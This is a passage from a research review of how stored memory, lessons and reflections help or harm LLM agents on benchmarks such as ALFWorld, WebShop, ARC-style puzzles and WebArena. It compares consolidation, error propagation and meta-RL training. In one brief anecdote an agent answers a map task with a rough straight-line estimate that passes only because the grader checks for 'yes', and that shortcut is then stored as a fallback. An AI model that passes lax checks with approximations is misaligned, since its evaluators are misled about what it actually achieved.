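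The same caution applies to a test of seven published memory methods. Every method declined from its peak in at least one setting, and the declines ranged from 0 to 50 points.

### How lessons go wrong

Zhang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. The first is grouping experiences that don't belong together. After ten passes through the 19 puzzles from all six families, GPT-5.4's memory held a single lesson: find the largest object, treat it as a frame, erase everything outside it and hollow out whatever is inside. This method worked for one family. A new puzzle required erasing every object of one colour. GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without the lesson, but with it, the model wrote a program that looked for a frame and returned an empty grid, and got none right.

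Forcing the model to consolidate made such mistakes more likely. When GPT-5.4 could choose what to keep, it took 71 steps and 568 puzzles to collect examples of all six families. A model that must write a lesson after every eight puzzles has to group them long before then.

The second failure is losing the conditions under which a lesson applies. One ScienceWorld lesson recommended using a lighter, fire source or oven to change a substance's state. That is reasonable for melting or boiling, but not for freezing, which is in the same group of tasks.

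Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Should an Agent Remember?*, found a similar problem in a lesson supported by many separate episodes. The lesson was to keep requesting pages of results until one had fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20, but the app returned five items by default, so the agent stopped after the first page and failed a task it had passed without memory. Rewording the lesson by hand to set an explicit limit and continue until a page is empty fixed the failure. The number of episodes supporting a lesson is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct.

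The third failure is overfitting, in which a lesson keeps details that mattered in only a few episodes. For example, an ALFWorld lesson on heating objects included the instruction to put the hot mug straight into the cabinet, although other heating tasks use other objects and destinations. When Zhang and colleagues repeatedly consolidated puzzles from one family, the solver kept its score on exact repeats but did much worse on simple variations.

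A single bad lesson can do a lot of damage. One of the eight WebShop workflows recommended going to the next page of results until a suitable product appeared, without defining "suitable". With all eight workflows, GPT-5.4-mini clicked "Next" 421 times in 50 episodes and succeeded in 7. Without that workflow, it clicked "Next" 181 times and succeeded in 14. GPT-5-mini succeeded 18 times with the workflow and 23 times without it. These gains in success could be due to chance (1.7 and 1.0 standard errors), but both models turned pages less than half as often without the workflow. That drop is more direct evidence than the MiniGrid tests that a written strategy can keep an agent repeating one action.

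*Always-On Agents*, a survey of persistent memory by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), attributes the harm in the study to the amount of text written over time rather than to any single bad entry. The WebShop workflow and the update that merged 50 lessons into one are both evidence against this explanation. Frequent updates may do harm mainly because each is another chance to write a bad entry.

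### Which part of the update does the damage

A streamed update could lose information in three ways. The model may leave out something important when it first turns a puzzle into a lesson. The earlier lessons it reads while writing may bias the new ones. And rewriting an old lesson may damage it. Zhang and colleagues streamed the same puzzles in the same order and varied what the updating model could see or do. GPT-5.4 then attempted 50 new puzzles from the same families.

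| What the updating model can do | Accuracy after 400 puzzles (%) |
|---|---|
| Read old lessons and rewrite them (the default) | 43.2 |
| Read old lessons but only add new ones | 50.0 |
| Read old lessons, add new ones and delete old ones | 64.0 |
| Add lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0 |
| Write no lessons and keep the solved puzzles | 76.6 |

Preventing rewriting gained 6.8 points, and also hiding the old lessons gained another 20. These figures suggest that leaving the old lessons visible does more damage than rewriting, although Zhang and colleagues conclude that rewriting is the most damaging part. The three middle rows appear to be single runs, and the default score varied between runs with a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

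The evidence against rewriting is stronger across all four versions the researchers tested. They updated memory after every puzzle or after every eight, with either forced or automatic consolidation. In every version, preventing rewriting raised the final score by 7 to 18 points. Letting the model delete whole lessons raised it by another 4 to 14 points.

Hiding the old lessons helped only when the model updated its memory after every puzzle. When it updated after every eight puzzles, hiding them lowered the score, and the memory eventually became too long for the prompt because the model had no access to what it had already written. Zhang and colleagues suggest that old lessons bias new ones but also help the model place new material, and that more bias accumulates over 400 single-puzzle updates than over 50 batched ones.

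The loss from first turning a puzzle into a lesson may be small. With lessons written without access to earlier ones, the score was 6.6 points lower than with the solved puzzles, but the solved puzzles included working code. When the researchers stored the solutions in plain language instead of code, the score was 70.4%, almost the same as with the lessons.

Less frequent updates also help. With forced consolidation after every 32 puzzles, final accuracy averaged 59.0%, higher than at either earlier checkpoint, so a late decline is not inevitable. Even the default procedure finished slightly above the no-memory average of 38.6%. Frequent rewriting therefore lost most of the possible benefit on new puzzles but did not clearly make the model worse than without memory; the clear losses were on puzzles it could already solve.

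### Is the prompt too long?

Long prompts could cause a similar decline if, as Yang and colleagues suggested for MiniGrid, extra text dilutes a model's attention. Zhang and colleagues tested this by filling the prompt with other puzzles. Increasing the number of unsolved puzzles from 400 to 3,200 lengthened the prompt from about 99,000 tokens to 791,000. GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2% to 42.0% and GPT-5.4's from 28.2% to 24.6%. When the added puzzles came with solutions, tripling their number lowered the scores of GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 by 1.6 to 2.2 points. None of these drops was statistically significant, and all were much smaller than the losses from repeated rewriting.

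The test compares a long prompt with a very long one, so it doesn't measure how much the first 99,000 tokens reduce performance. They may reduce it somewhat, since GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6% in the separate runs without memory. But prompt length can't explain why streamed lessons did worse than the records they were drawn from, because the records take up more of the prompt.

Another test suggests that the solver was following bad advice. The researchers used GEPA, a method that improves prompts automatically, on the memory left after ten rounds of streaming. Accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. The improved prompt instructed the solver to treat any stored strategy "only as a tentative hint" and to work from the examples first.

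### Keeping the records

Zhang and colleagues also gave agents the stored records directly, without merging them into shared lessons. On ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini's success rate rose from 54% with no memory to 90% with all the records. Past experience itself therefore does not necessarily harm agents.

The next table compares the records with three methods that distil lessons from them. In this test, ACE had no access to correct solutions. The first two rows are averages of four repeats.

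| Test and model | No memory (%) | All records (%) | ACE (%) | AWM (%) | Dynamic Cheatsheet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 51.6 | 91.1 | 75.3 | 69.1 | 57.1 |
| ALFWorld, GPT-5-mini | 50.5 | 81.9 | 60.4 | 46.4 | 48.2 |
| ALFWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79 | 92 | 73 | 81 | 81 |
| AppWorld, GPT-5.4-mini | 52 | 59 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B | 66 | 73 | 65 | 68 | 68 |
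| AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 66 | 74 | 68 | 64 |

Lessons usually helped on ALFWorld, but less than the records did. In some other cases, lessons worked better than the records. ACE had the best result for Claude Haiku 4.5 on AppWorld, and with correct solutions it raised Qwen3.5-27B to 76% there. On WebShop, GPT-5-mini earned a higher average reward with AWM's workflows (0.59) than with all the records (0.53).

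The records in this comparison were not completely raw. For ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 turned each trajectory into a description, a cleaned-up sequence of steps and some advice. For AppWorld, Qwen3.5-27B summarised each trajectory in prose. But each summary covered only one episode, and no model later merged or edited it. The ALFWorld trajectories also came from GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-nano rather than the acting agents, so the 90% figure reflects the value of good examples more than that of an agent's notes on itself.

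On the puzzle stream, agents that could choose whether to consolidate soon filled their memory with solved puzzles and wrote few lessons. When they could read only the lessons, their accuracy fell to the no-memory level. Zhang and colleagues report that free choice doubled accuracy compared with forced consolidation, but their ten-run averages show no consistent advantage. Forced consolidation finished 5.8 points ahead with single puzzles, 8.0 points behind with batches of 8, and 3.6 points behind with batches of 32. Those averages may come from tests in which agents could read only the lessons.

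Ding and colleagues list other studies in which showing an agent its recent history worked better than purpose-built memory. But that history grows without limit, and some models do better with less material. Jayaram and colleagues tested lessons that each agent had drawn from its own AppWorld trajectories. The lessons were merged once and not revised afterwards. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 79.8% of tasks without memory, 82.7% with 12 general rules and 89.3% with all 191 lightly merged lessons. Most of those 191 came from a single episode each, and a short summary drops that kind of detail. For the weaker gpt-oss-120b, all 199 lessons raised completion from 39.9% to 51.2%, while a selection of about 29 raised it to 55.4%. The difference between the full set and the selection is seven tasks, and Jayaram and colleagues treat gaps of fewer than five as noise.

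Keeping each lesson linked to its source is another way to limit the damage. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) presents WikiTrace, which never edits or merges lessons and lets the acting agent open the trajectory behind any of them. Across eight sets of tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash averaged 79.5% without memory, 87.0% with the lessons alone and 90.2% when it could also check the sources. ExpeL, which adds, edits and removes rules as it reads more trajectories, averaged 80.3%.

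Lee and colleagues also measured how often agents failed tasks that they usually solved without memory. This happened 6.5% of the time with the lessons alone and 4.5% with WikiTrace. Rerunning the agent without memory gave 9.7%, so a new failure in an agent with memory is often ordinary variation. To find the failures that memory caused, they had a language model examine 355 cases in which an agent with memory failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. In 52% of these cases, the agent had followed something in its memory. The most common problem was that the stored item was wrong.

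Repeated updating does not always make an agent worse. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash after it had built up experience over a series of tasks. With ACE, its ALFWorld success rose from 78.4% to 97.8% and its ScienceWorld score from 66.9 to 91.9. Two other memory methods lowered the ScienceWorld score to below 60. Zeng and colleagues' system, Hippocam, repeatedly condenses older material but lets the agent recover the original messages. It scored 97.8% on ALFWorld and 81.9 on ScienceWorld. A single score after one series of tasks can't show whether performance had already peaked, but on a stream of medical diagnosis questions, Hippocam's cumulative accuracy was still rising between the 150th question and the 300th. The agent received the correct answer after every one of these questions, so it had a reliable way to correct a bad lesson.

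## Errors carried from one task to the next

Zhang and colleagues kept the trajectories fixed in their consolidation tests, so a bad lesson could not spoil the experience from which the next one was drawn. When an agent learns as it works, a bad lesson can spoil that experience, because the agent's memory affects its actions and the record of those actions goes back into its memory.

### Copying the most similar past case

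Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, studied this loop in agents that stored whole cases (a task and the agent's output) instead of lessons. One agent wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, one planned a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identified attacks in network traffic. All three used GPT-4o-mini. For each new task, a program found the one to four most similar stored cases and added them to the prompt as examples.

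For the hospital agent, the researchers used embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) to measure how closely the new question matched the nearest stored question. They compared the new program with the stored one using a tool that detects copied code. As the memory grew, the running averages of the two similarities rose together. Xiong and colleagues call this experience-following, meaning that the agent's output resembles a past output more closely when the two cases are more alike.

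The correlation alone is weak evidence of copying, because similar questions tend to have similar correct answers. Two programs that count patients with different diseases would be similar even if the agent ignored its memory. For the driving agent, the published definition compares the planned path with the correct path instead of the stored one, so read literally, it measures accuracy.

In a second test, which gives better evidence, the driving agent received the same retrieved cases but with the correct path in place of its own stored output. The agent did better with the correct paths from the start, and the gap widened over time when the program stored every case or every case that a language model approved. Errors in the stored outputs therefore made later outputs worse, and those outputs then became examples themselves. Xiong and colleagues call this error propagation.

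### Choosing what to store and what to delete

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed correctly under four storage rules.

| What the program adds to memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the starting cases | 16.89 | 40.53 | 60.25 |
| Every case | 13.04 | 32.48 | 60.00 |
| Cases that a language model approves | 31.35 | 37.03 | 60.67 |
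| Cases that pass a check against the correct answer | 38.86 | 50.94 | 63.33 |

Storing everything lowered the hospital agent's score by 3.7 standard errors and the driving agent's by 5.3, assuming the tasks are independent. For the network agent, the difference was three tasks out of 1,200. The agents started with 100 to 180 reference cases in memory, so none of these comparisons is with an agent that has no memory. As each agent stored more of its own cases, they displaced the reference cases from the prompt.

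The strict check worked best for all three agents, but it required the correct answers, which an agent in ordinary use rarely has. Approval by a language model helped the hospital agent greatly, but the driving agent performed worse than it had with its starting memory.

Whether deletion helped also depended on the quality of the judge. One rule removed a case after several retrievals if the tasks that used it had gone badly on average. This raised the three scores to 42.65%, 51.81% and 67.67% when the judgments were strict, but lowered the network agent's score from 60.67% to 53.08% when a language model made them, probably because the model sometimes rated good cases as bad. With strict judgments, also deleting rarely used cases shrank the hospital agent's memory further, from 784 cases to 248, with no loss of accuracy.

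### How a deleted lesson can return

An agent that stores lessons has a second way to pass on errors, according to Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. In propagation, the agent retrieves a faulty lesson and acts on it. In what they call error reproduction, a model later reads the record of those actions and writes a new lesson with the same fault. An invented household example shows the cycle:

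1. The agent has to heat a mug. It opens several cabinets before going to the microwave, and the task succeeds. A model reads the trajectory and writes the lesson "Search the cabinets before using the microwave."
2. The next task is to heat an egg, which is in plain view on the countertop. The agent follows the lesson and opens six cabinets, wasting twelve steps. It then heats the egg and succeeds.
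3. A maintenance program finds that the lesson wastes steps and deletes it.
4. A model reads the egg trajectory, which is still in memory. The record shows a success that began with six cabinets, so the model writes "Start heating tasks by checking every cabinet and drawer."
5. In a kitchen with 25 cabinets and drawers, the agent follows the new lesson. Going to each one and opening it takes two steps, so the agent reaches its 50-step limit before it heats anything.

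Deleting the first lesson left the egg trajectory in place. To stop the cycle, the program would also have had to remove that trajectory, keep it away from the model that writes lessons, or reject the second lesson.

Wang and colleagues express these options as a product. The probability that one round of lesson writing stores a faulty lesson after exposure to an earlier faulty one is

q × α × η

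Here q is the probability that the model reads a trajectory made under a faulty lesson, α is the probability that it then writes a faulty lesson, and η is the probability that the program stores that lesson. If these are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.8, their product is 0.16. Setting any of the three to zero breaks the cycle. The formula only multiplies conditional probabilities, so it doesn't imply that errors accumulate.

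Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, found a strategy that spread through an agent's memory. The agent had to use a map website to check whether a university was within an hour's drive of Pittsburgh's airport. The site showed no route, so the agent calculated the straight-line distance with the haversine formula, multiplied it by 1.3 and estimated a drive of 20 to 40 minutes. The grader required only the word "yes", so the agent passed, and a model stored the method as a "robust routing fallback".

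On later map tasks, the agent retrieved notes on this method more and more often, especially when the method had entered its memory early. The method gives a rough estimate, which can be enough to answer a yes-or-no question but not a request for an exact travel time. The researchers counted mentions of the formula, which doesn't separate reuse of the first note from new notes that repeat it. They also did not measure how many tasks the agent failed because of the method.

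### Ten rounds of learning

Wang and colleagues compared forms of memory over ten rounds on ALFWorld, WebShop and ScienceWorld, using three backbone models. In each round, the agent attempted 50 training tasks and updated its memory. The researchers then froze the memory and tested the agent on separate tasks.

Three of the four memories store trajectories, lessons or both. The fourth, the researchers' own Anti-Persistence method, keeps trajectories, writes guidance from them for the current task, and then discards the guidance. The table gives the percentage of test tasks solved after the tenth round, averaged over three runs. The plain agent uses ReAct prompting without memory.

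| Test and model | Plain agent | Reflexion | ExpeL | Trajectories | Lessons | Both | Anti-Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 29.3 | 46.7 | 7.2 | 41.6 | 42.7 | 33.3 | 54.7 |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 33.3 | 45.3 | 38.0 | 45.3 | 37.3 | 35.3 | 46.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 9.4 | 22.8 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 18.9 | 7.2 | 30.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 70.4 | 87.3 | 88.0 | 84.4 | 84.7 | 81.9 | 96.0 |
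| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 36.0 | 47.3 | 47.3 | 50.7 | 38.3 | 47.0 | 54.0 |
| ScienceWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 27.2 | 33.9 | 32.8 | 43.8 | 34.0 | 36.3 | 52.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 72.7 | 98.0 | 96.7 | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.3 | 97.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma-4-31B | 43.3 | 50.0 | 38.6 | 48.0 | 45.3 | 51.3 | 53.3 |
| ScienceWorld, Gemma-4-31B | 44.2 | 44.5 | 51.3 | 51.7 | 46.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

ExpeL, the rule-editing method, scored below the plain agent in three of the nine settings. The most striking case was ALFWorld with Llama-4-Scout, where it scored 7.2%, about a quarter of the plain agent's score. It beat the plain agent in the other six settings, and the memory that held only lessons did so in all nine. Stored lessons therefore usually helped, but they were less useful than trajectories, which scored higher in seven of the nine settings.

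ExpeL's collapse also depends on the model or the set-up. When Lee and colleagues ran ExpeL with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ALFWorld's 134 test games, success rose from 94.3% without memory to 98.0%. They did find a faulty rule, under which a lamp task ends once the object is beside the lit lamp. The rule contradicted the trajectory it came from, and an agent that followed it failed a task it could solve without memory. A language model attributed 31 of 101 such failures with ExpeL to wrong memory items, compared with 2 of 68 with AWM, which learns only from successes.

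With ExpeL on ScienceWorld, Llama-4-Scout averaged only 1.15 calls per task when its memory held both trajectories and lessons, compared with 5.25 when it held trajectories alone. Most episodes with both must have ended almost as soon as they began. Wang and colleagues suggest premature termination but did not find its cause, which could be a faulty lesson or a prompt that disrupted the agent's replies.

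### Did Reflexion have extra attempts?

Reflexion scored above the plain agent in all nine settings, though by only 0.3 points on ScienceWorld with Gemma-4-31B. Reflexion normally retries a failed task, and Wang and colleagues do not report whether it could do so on the test tasks, so the gains may come from retries rather than from the self-written reflections.

Extra attempts could account for much of Reflexion's gain. With Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld, two independent attempts at the plain agent's 29.3% success rate would solve up to 50% of the tasks, more than Reflexion's 46.7%. With Qwen3-Coder-Next, two attempts would solve up to 91%, compared with Reflexion's 87.3%. The tiny gain on ScienceWorld with Gemma-4-31B is evidence against this explanation, since a second attempt would normally solve at least a few more tasks. The Reflexion results can't show how much the reflections contributed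 because there was no condition in which the agent retried tasks without memory.

### Using a lesson once and discarding it

Before each task, Anti-Persistence chooses among four ways of using past trajectories. It can show them directly, extract patterns of action from successes, write a broader plan from successes, or write warnings from failures. To choose, it looks up as many as ten similar past tasks and gives each option the score

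average reward + 0.5 × √(ln N ÷ n)

where N is the number of similar tasks found and n is the number that used the option. The average gives more weight to closer and more recent tasks, and the reward is 1 for a success, minus 0.05 if the option required an extra model call. The second term favours options with little evidence. With ten similar tasks, an option that the agent has tried twice gets a bonus of 0.54, and one it has tried four times gets 0.38.

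The most direct test of storage compared two versions of this method. Both generated guidance for the current task, but only one stored it for later tasks.

| Test and model | Discarded (%) | Stored (%) | Difference | Plain agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, Llama-4-Scout | 54.7 | 26.7 | +28.0 | 29.3 |
| WebShop, Llama-4-Scout | 46.3 | 34.0 | +12.3 | 33.3 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 96.0 | 92.7 | +3.3 | 70.4 |
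| WebShop, Qwen3-Coder-Next | 54.0 | 47.3 | +6.7 | 36.0 |

For Llama-4-Scout, storing the guidance removed nearly all the benefit of memory and left the ALFWorld score 2.6 points below the plain agent's, a difference well within the variation between runs. Qwen3-Coder-Next kept most of its gain whether or not the guidance was stored.

The smaller differences may not be reliable. Wang and colleagues varied three settings of Anti-Persistence with Qwen3-Coder-Next: how fast old results lose weight, how many trajectories it retrieves and how many past results it consults. All eight alternatives scored between 86.0% and 92.0% on ALFWorld, compared with 96.0% for the default and 92.7% for the version that stored its guidance. The scores also varied unevenly. Keeping a result's weight constant, instead of multiplying it by 0.998 after each later result, lowered the score by 7.3 points. The default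 may have been lucky on these test tasks, or the researchers may have chosen it because it did well on them. The 28-point difference with Llama-4-Scout is much too large to explain this way.

Even without a cycle, a bad lesson might mislead every agent that reads it, or old lessons might take up prompt space that trajectories would otherwise fill. In a separate WebShop test, the lesson-only memory's score rose from 38.7% to 46.0% when GPT-5.5 screened new lessons before the program stored them. When the researchers added the screened lessons to Anti-Persistence, its score fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. The added lessons never changed, so reproduction can't explain that fall.

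Wrong advice also did little immediate damage in a small AppWorld test. Qwen3-Coder-Next solved 23% of 30 tasks without lessons, 40% with correct lessons and 20% with lessons that GPT-5.5 had deliberately made wrong. The wrong lessons reduced the number of solved tasks by about one.

### Evidence for the cycle itself

Wang and colleagues looked for error reproduction in their logs. They flagged a lesson as harmful if the success rate was at least five percentage points lower in test episodes that retrieved it than in episodes that did not. For each new lesson, they then traced which earlier lessons had been in the prompt during the trajectories that produced it. In most of the six settings they examined, a new lesson was more likely to be flagged if any of those earlier lessons had been flagged. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Llama-4-Scout on ALFWorld.

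This is a correlation, as the researchers acknowledge, and task difficulty could explain it. If heating tasks are hard, for example, even correct lessons about heating get flagged, because the program retrieves them mostly for tasks that often fail. New lessons from those tasks are also about heating, so they get flagged for the same reason, without inheriting any error. The results also omit the number of lessons in each group, so chance is hard to rule out. To test for causation, researchers could plant a false lesson, let the agent act on it, delete it, and check whether the same false rule returned more often than in a control run.

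Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test with chatbots in *When Errors Become Memories*. They wrote 144 conversations of 15 turns and inserted one false statement, such as a wrong detail about the user's plans, into the chatbot's third reply. One model updated the chatbot's memory after every turn, and another played the user. The researchers controlled whether the false statement reached the memory, the user's next question, both or neither.

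The error faded over time. With Qwen2.5 7B, the share of replies containing it was 58 percentage points higher than in the clean version one turn later, but only 4 points higher after twelve turns. The error lasted longer in memory than in ordinary replies, and direct questions could still bring it out. It also lasted longer when the program stored each exchange as a separate entry than when a model kept rewriting one summary. So although rewriting damaged good lessons in the consolidation tests, it can also remove a false fact.

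Xiao and colleagues then repaired some of the conversations before the third turn after the error. Restoring a clean memory removed 70.2% of the remaining effect, restoring the clean dialogue removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. An error can therefore persist after the memory is repaired if the dialogue still contains it, much as a trajectory can remain after a lesson is deleted. But the false statements concerned facts rather than strategies, and their influence shrank instead of growing. The experiment supports part of the proposed cycle but does not show that agents become steadily worse.

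### Repeated runs and shuffled tasks

Feedback between memory and experience also makes results harder to measure. One lucky success or unlucky failure early in a run can leave the agent with a good or bad lesson that affects hundreds of later tasks. Task results within a run are therefore not independent, as with the MiniGrid episodes that shared a policy summary.

In August 2026, Ye and colleagues re-evaluated two memory methods, AWM and ReasoningBank, running each experiment three times. ReasoningBank writes up to three lessons after every success or failure and retrieves the most relevant ones for later tasks. The main tests used GPT-5-mini on WebArena and on VisualWebArena, a version that also requires the agent to interpret images.

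Scores varied between runs even without memory. On WebArena's 180 GitLab tasks, the best and worst of three no-memory runs differed by 4.4 points. With ReasoningBank, the gap was 7.8 points. If researchers run each agent only once, a difference this large can look like a gain or a loss even when the methods are equally good.

Ye and colleagues conclude that memory can amplify this variation, because the spread between runs increased in 17 of 24 comparisons. If the comparisons were independent, that many increases would occur by chance about 3% of the time, but pairs of comparisons share a baseline. With two other models on WebArena, ReasoningBank increased the spread in only 12 of 24 comparisons.

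The order of the tasks had a clearer effect. The default order runs roughly from easy to hard. On WebArena, the no-memory agent solved about 75% of the earliest tasks but less than 40% of those after the 150th. The first lessons therefore come mostly from successes and can help with every later task, while lessons from the failures near the end can affect only the few tasks that remain.

The researchers shuffled the tasks in two different ways. The table shows average success rates over three runs.

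| Test and method | No memory (%) | Default order (%) | First shuffle (%) | Second shuffle (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.8 | 56.3 | 49.8 | 50.7 |
| WebArena, AWM | 54.8 | 54.1 | 49.1 | 49.8 |
| VisualWebArena, ReasoningBank | 54.9 | 55.6 | 56.0 | 56.4 |
| VisualWebArena, AWM | 54.9 | 54.5 | 52.4 | 52.9 |

On WebArena, ReasoningBank's 1.5-point gain in the default task order became an average loss of 4.5 points when the tasks were shuffled. The gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.23, or 0.07 with six runs). The loss is harder to attribute to noise, because the published spreads imply a standard error of less than one point for the difference if the six groups of WebArena tasks vary independently.

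Memory may not be the only cause of the loss. Ye and colleagues report the no-memory agent's results only for the default task order. Some WebArena tasks change the simulated websites, so if the program did not restore the sites after every task, shuffling the tasks could have made later ones harder for any agent. Running the no-memory agent on the shuffled tasks would show whether the new order itself made the tasks harder.

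Shuffling the tasks did not hurt ReasoningBank on VisualWebArena, and its effect on WebArena varied between models. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.0% without memory, 51.0% in the default order and 48.0% after the first shuffle. GPT-OSS-120B scored 40.6%, 40.5% and 37.0% in the same conditions. An easy-to-hard order can exaggerate the value of memory, but two shuffles are too few to show how memory would perform in a typical order.

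### What richer task information restored

Ye and colleagues read ReasoningBank's notes and found that many rested on a misunderstanding of the task. One request was for "something that could alleviate" teeth grinding, and the expected answer was a mouth guard from a shopping site. The agent gave medical advice, failed, and then stored a lesson about asking patients for more detail. In another task, it correctly reported that a customer had spent $0.00, but the grader accepted only "0". The resulting lesson was to check other accounts for missing orders. The model that wrote the lessons also didn't account for the agent being limited to a browser, so it often recommended methods that required direct access to a site's software.

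The lesson-writing model then received three kinds of extra information: the grading criteria and results, a record of which clicks and text entries had failed, and instructions on what the agent could and could not do. With all three, ReasoningBank's score rose from 49.8% to 52.7% in the first shuffled order and by 1.1 points in the second.

Ye and colleagues report that this recovered 31% of the loss, apparently measured from ReasoningBank's score in the default order. Measured from the no-memory score, the recovery is about 44%, but the agent still scored 2 to 3 points lower than it would have without notes.

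Even this partial recovery required information that an agent reflecting on its own work would not normally have. The grading criteria sometimes contained the correct answer, and the lesson-writing model had access to the true outcome of each attempt. Ye and colleagues did not identify what caused the rest of the loss.

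## Agents trained to use their own reflections

Most of the agents described so far ran on models that hadn't been trained to learn from notes about their own failures, so the harm could come from lack of practice. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't supply that practice, because it rewards each episode separately and leaves earlier attempts out of the prompt. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced LaMer, a training method in which the agent attempts the same task several times in a row and writes a reflection after each failure.

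### Rewarding a failed attempt for a later success

Each round of practice in LaMer has up to three episodes, all from the same starting state. After a failure, the program adds the agent's reflection and the record of the attempt to the next prompt. The round ends when the agent succeeds or runs out of episodes.

An action at step t of episode n gets credit for

G(n, t) = g(n, t) + Σ γᵐ⁻ⁿ × g(m, 0), summed from m = n + 1 to N − 1

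Here g(n, t) is the discounted reward from that step to the end of the episode, g(m, 0) is the reward for all of a later episode m, and N is the number of episodes, which are numbered from zero. The discount γ sets how much weight later episodes get. Training maximises the expected value of G(0, 0), the total for the round. With the default γ of 0.6, a failed first episode is credited with 60% of the reward if the second succeeds, or 36% if only the third does. Each reflection is trained on the reward from the episode that follows it.

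Suppose an agent can play cautiously, with a 40% chance of success on every attempt, or explore, with a 20% chance on the first attempt and 80% afterwards because of what it has learned. Training on single episodes favours caution. Over three episodes, with a discount factor γ of 0.6 and a reward of 1 for the first success, the expected return is 0.60 for caution and 0.63 for exploration. If γ were below about 0.51, caution would have the higher return. A γ of 0.6 worked well for two of the three games tested, while 0.9 worked better for MineSweeper.

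Other researchers have applied cross-episode training to search agents (*Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Reflection for Agentic Search*, 2026) and to games against other players (*MAGE*, 2026).

### Gains over ordinary reinforcement learning

Jiang and colleagues compared LaMer with ordinary reinforcement learning methods by training Qwen3-4B on WebShop and two puzzles, Sokoban and MineSweeper. In Sokoban, the agent pushes boxes onto targets and can get a box permanently stuck in a corner. In MineSweeper, it opens cells and must avoid hidden mines. GiGPO was the strongest ordinary method they tried. LaMer used the same number of episodes per update as GiGPO but took about twice as long to train because its episodes have to run in sequence.

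The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within one, two and three attempts.

| Test | Untrained, no reflections | Untrained, Reflexion | GiGPO | LaMer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 6.8 / 9.8 / 12.9 | 6.4 / 9.8 / 12.1 | 41.6 / 43.6 / 44.1 | 42.4 / 52.0 / 55.9 |
| MineSweeper | 4.5 / 6.6 / 8.6 | 5.5 / 7.2 / 9.8 | 52.0 / 54.9 / 55.1 | 44.1 / 66.4 / 74.4 |
| WebShop | 1.4 / 2.1 / 2.3 | 2.7 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 73.4 / 74.6 / 75.2 | 67.8 / 84.4 / 89.1 |

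Within three attempts, LaMer leads GiGPO by 11.8 points on Sokoban, 19.3 on MineSweeper and 13.9 on WebShop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and WebShop gains.) On the first attempt, LaMer trails GiGPO on MineSweeper and WebShop, as expected of an agent that gives up some early success to explore.

The untrained model gained almost nothing from its reflections. Between the first and third attempts, its Sokoban score rose by 5.7 points with them and 6.1 without, and the differences on the other two tests were equally small. It solved so few tasks that any harm from the reflections would have been hard to detect. Training therefore made unhelpful reflections useful, but they hadn't clearly lowered the score before training.

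Jiang and colleagues gave reflections and past trajectories to the GiGPO agent, which had practised the tasks but not the use of such notes. Its three-attempt score rose to 47.9% on Sokoban and 60.4% on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0% on WebShop. It still scored 8 to 15 points below LaMer, and this gap is the best evidence in the study that practice with feedback adds something beyond skill at the task. The researchers did not give the trained agent's reflections to the untrained model, which would have tested whether better notes are enough.

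LaMer's lead may come partly from more varied attempts. Its attempts differed from one another more than those of the agents trained by ordinary reinforcement learning, and GiGPO without memory gained at most 3.1 points from two extra attempts. Running LaMer with its memory wiped between attempts would separate the effect of variety from the effect of memory.

The researchers also trained Llama 3.1 8B, the model whose performance collapsed in MiniGrid when it read its own policy summaries. On MineSweeper, it improved from 47.7% to 65.6% over three attempts with LaMer, compared with 39.1% to 42.2% with GiGPO. On Sokoban, LaMer led GiGPO by 14.0 points after three attempts, but it already led by 11.7 points on the first attempt, before the agent had any reflection to read.

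### Reflections without trajectories

By default, LaMer's agent sees both its reflections and the records of its failed attempts. Jiang and colleagues also trained agents with only one of the two. These are the scores within three attempts:

| Memory between attempts | Sokoban (%) | MineSweeper (%) | WebShop (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectories only | 34.8 | 69.5 | 89.3 |
| Reflections only | 56.4 | 80.5 | 92.8 |
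| Both | 55.9 | 74.4 | 89.1 |

Reflections alone beat trajectories alone on all three tests, and adding trajectories to reflections brought no gain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that reflections give shorter and more focused guidance. Raw records usually beat distilled lessons in the earlier consolidation tests, but those lessons merged many tasks, whereas a LaMer reflection concerns the task the agent is about to repeat. The agents in the earlier tests also had not been trained to use the lessons.

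With only trajectories, the Sokoban agent also scored 9.3 points below GiGPO, which had no memory. Practice across episodes evidently doesn't make every kind of feedback useful. The published scores don't include a measure of variation between training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

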